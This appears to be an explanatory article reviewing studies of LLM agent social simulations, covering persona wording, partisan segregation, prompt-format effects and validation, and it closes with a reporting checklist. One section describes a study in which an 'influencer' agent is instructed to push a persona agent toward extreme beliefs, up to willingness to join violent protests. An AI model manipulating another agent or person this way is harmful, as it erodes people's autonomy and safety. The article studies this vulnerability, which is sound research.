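The E-I index compares external ties, which connect people from different parties, with internal ties, which connect people from the same party:

E-I index = (external ties − internal ties) / (external ties + internal ties)

The index runs from −1, when no ties cross party lines, to 1, when all of them do. If 8 of every 100 ties cross party lines, it is (8 − 92) / 100 = −0.84. At the legislators' 21.5%, it would be −0.57.

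The index doesn't adjust for group size. If two parties are equally large, following people at random gives an index of about 0. If 90% of people belong to one party, random following gives about −0.64, which could be mistaken for strong segregation. The party balance is worth checking before comparing two networks.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reported the average of −0.84 in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, an earlier study that used the same platform and personas from the same survey. They tested six changes, including a chronological feed, more posts from the other party and hidden follower counts. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced segregation the most, but it moved the index only to −0.74, raising the share of cross-party ties from 8% to 13%. Completely hiding biographies made little difference.

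Larooij and Törnberg suggested that the problems might lie in the basic architecture of social media, but warned that their findings were not definitive. The news coverage was less cautious. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), a preliminary version of the ablation study, cites an article headlined "Social media probably can't be fixed".

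Removing a few sentences from the personas reduced segregation far more than any of the six platform changes did. The personas were enough to produce the original segregation, so it is poor evidence about social media. But the ablation study doesn't show that platforms are harmless, because it wasn't designed to test them and didn't measure another of the original findings, that the top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers. Törnberg worked on both studies, so the ablation study is partly a test of his own earlier result.

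### Why a few sentences matter so much

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be salience, or how prominent something is in a person's mind. Carol may not care about journalists, but the model receives her survey answer about them as an instruction every time it acts, even when it reads a post about gardening. Even a sentence such as "You never talk about politics" may draw the model's attention to politics.

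To test this, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political segregation stayed the same in every version. As they removed the political sentences, agents became more divided over soccer, although the increase was uneven and soon levelled off. The division over soccer never became as strong as the political one.

The test shows that adding one non-political sentence doesn't weaken the effect of the political ones. It also fits the idea that removing some sentences gives more weight to those that remain. But it can't establish that salience caused the segregation. The model's training text presumably contains far more about Democrats and Republicans disliking each other than about soccer fans avoiding everyone else, so the party label may itself prompt hostility. That would also explain why soccer had a weaker effect. Since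 the agents share news headlines, they may also have more chances to reveal their politics than their taste in sport.

A more direct test would be to ask respondents how much each issue matters to them, then compare personas with and without that information. The personas in the study already listed the problems each person considered most important, but their other opinions weren't ranked by importance. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews might help, but they did not test this. In the 1,052-person study, interviews combined with survey answers reduced exaggerated partisanship but didn't eliminate it.

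### Choosing friends by party

A party label can divide a network even when the personas have no love and hate lists. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024), a model chose friends for 50 personas with only a gender, age, race, religion and political affiliation each. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other.

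The researchers measured political homophily, the tendency to form ties with people who share one's politics, by dividing the observed share of ties between groups by the share expected by chance, which adjusts for group size. When GPT-3.5 Turbo chose friends for one persona at a time, ties between parties were 82% rarer than random choice would produce. They were 66% rarer when the model could also see the friendships formed so far. On Twitter, they were 47% rarer, and this figure may overstate homophily among ordinary users because the sample consisted of people who followed politicians. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines.

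In real populations, party is related to race, religion and gender, so a model that appears to choose friends by party could be choosing by one of those instead. Chang and colleagues shuffled the attributes among personas to remove these relationships, and political homophily was still the strongest. Politics also appeared in 86.7% of the model's stated reasons for choosing a friend, twice as often as religion. These reasons agree with the shuffling test, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

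Adding interests didn't help, because a model wrote them from the same demographics. It gave "social justice" as an interest to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. The soccer sentences in the other study had no political meaning and didn't help either. However, neither study gave the agents real people's interests in any detail.

The networks were realistic in other ways, such as how many friends people had and how often their friends knew one another. A researcher could easily take this as evidence that the model also represented the politics accurately.

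### The same persona in prose and in bullet points

Format alone can also change how agents treat one another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

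All the agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants as many points as possible, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The difference was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A study that used just one of these models could therefore conclude that format has a very large effect or almost none.

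*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, examined whether interaction makes the problem worse. When GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list, a difference of 75 points. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, such as always cooperating or copying the last move, the format changed cooperation by only 27 points on average. Retaliation is a likely reason for the larger effect between agents, since one agent's defection can lead the other to defect in the next round.

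Interaction also increased the effect of format with Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points with DeepSeek. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't show how sensitive a whole simulation will be.

The follow-up also compared prose and bullet formats in a social network of 100 agents whose opinions on AI regulation never changed. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose, agents interacted more often with agents who disagreed with them, and the network ended up less divided. These differences would not show up in a count of how often agents post or reply.

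The team's two papers report different findings on which other settings matter. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents more recommended posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, how often agents became active mattered, but the number of recommended posts didn't. The results of a robustness check can depend on details of the set-up, so one check isn't enough to conclude that a setting doesn't affect the results.

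### Arguing agents into extreme positions

In these networks, the agents' personas fixed their opinions. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), one agent tries to change another's opinions. The researchers built 3,309 personas from the 2024 General Social Survey, using data on demographics, politics, religion, happiness and whether the respondent thought most people can be trusted. One persona is a 34-year-old secretary with three children and slightly conservative views, whom the model named Yolanda Cruz.

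A small Llama model played each persona in a 30-turn conversation with an "influencer", another copy of the model instructed to make the persona's belief more extreme. In one condition, the influencer reinforced a belief that seemed important to the persona, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life". In the other, it promoted a belief the persona cared little about, such as "Violets are more appealing than roses". Every five turns, the persona rated how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would go to war for the belief or join a protest that might turn violent.

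Both kinds of influence made the answers more extreme than neutral conversations did, and reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect. Attitudes to related beliefs also became more extreme. A small Qwen model showed the same general pattern.

Some of this could be imitation. The influencer's instructions said it would spend 80 hours a week on the belief and pay $10,000 a month to support it, whereas the neutral version would give nothing. The spread to related beliefs makes it less likely that copying these numbers explains the whole effect, but a model that tends to agree with its partner might agree about related topics too. In about 2.5% of conversations about important beliefs, the agents also mistakenly rated opponents of the belief more warmly than supporters, often because they had confused the two groups.

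Seckin and colleagues explicitly reject reading these results as evidence about which Americans are easiest to radicalize, even though every persona comes from a real respondent. They say that AI agents are not models of humans and that the study concerns the weaknesses of AI agents. If an agent would go to war over retirement, we learn almost nothing about the person whose survey answers it received. The study also has no condition without personas, so it can't show how much those answers contributed.

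### Checking a simulated effect against people

Some simulations fare better in comparisons with people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. Its 13,835 agents each had a name, age, gender and level of education, but no stated politics. The agents saw feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

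Replacing two of the 40 posts with news raised the share of the agents' actions that involved news from 1.1% to 7.6%. Engagement rose 6.5 percentage points for a roughly 5-point increase in exposure, a ratio of about 1.3. Li and colleagues compared results of this kind with an experiment on real users and found an effect in the same direction, with a similar ratio.

The comparison is loose because the human study measured news watching instead of likes and comments. It also covers only the addition of news. Moving the two news posts to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, raising news to 40.8% of actions, but Li and colleagues had no human result to compare it with. They also excluded 1,165 agents that never did anything, although many real users mostly read.

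The design may also have helped, because these agents reacted to posts by real accounts and so couldn't take another agent's exaggerated behaviour as evidence about the world.

### What to demand from a published simulation

The checks a study needs depend on its claims. In the first of their two papers, Ye and colleagues ask for modest evidence when a simulation is used only to suggest ideas for further research, more when it is used to explain why something happens, and the most when it is used to recommend a policy. A small exploratory study can therefore test a few choices and list the rest, which addresses the objection that testing every choice would take too many resources.

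Michailidis and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting personas, which forms the basis for most of the rules below. A reader should demand:

1. **The exact persona text and the rule behind each sentence.** "Ratings of 10 or below became 'You hate'" lets someone else check the effect of that choice. "We based the personas on survey data" doesn't.
2. **The private persona and the public profile, shown separately.** Changing one had a large effect in the ablation study, while changing the other had almost none.
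3. **A list of which sentences are meant to direct behaviour and which are only background.** The model won't necessarily treat them differently, so the researchers need to test whether it does.
4. **Results with parts of the persona removed.** The researchers should remove each part alone and in combination, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.
5. **Results with the same facts in another format.** If the conclusion changes between prose and bullets, it depends on the prompt.
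6. **Results from several families of models.** The report should include the size of the effect in each, as well as its direction.
7. **Comparisons with several real findings, including the ones the simulation failed to match.** It is best to choose these before running the simulation.
8. **The spread of the agents' behaviour as well as the average.** Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half checked this, and most of those found less variety than among people. When variety is too low, they would limit the claims to broad patterns in the group as a whole.
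9. **Variation in whatever the conclusion is about.** Larooij and Törnberg did vary the platform, but with personas that made ties between parties very unlikely, so even a good change had little chance to show its effect. A conclusion about platforms needs tests of each change with more than one version of the personas.
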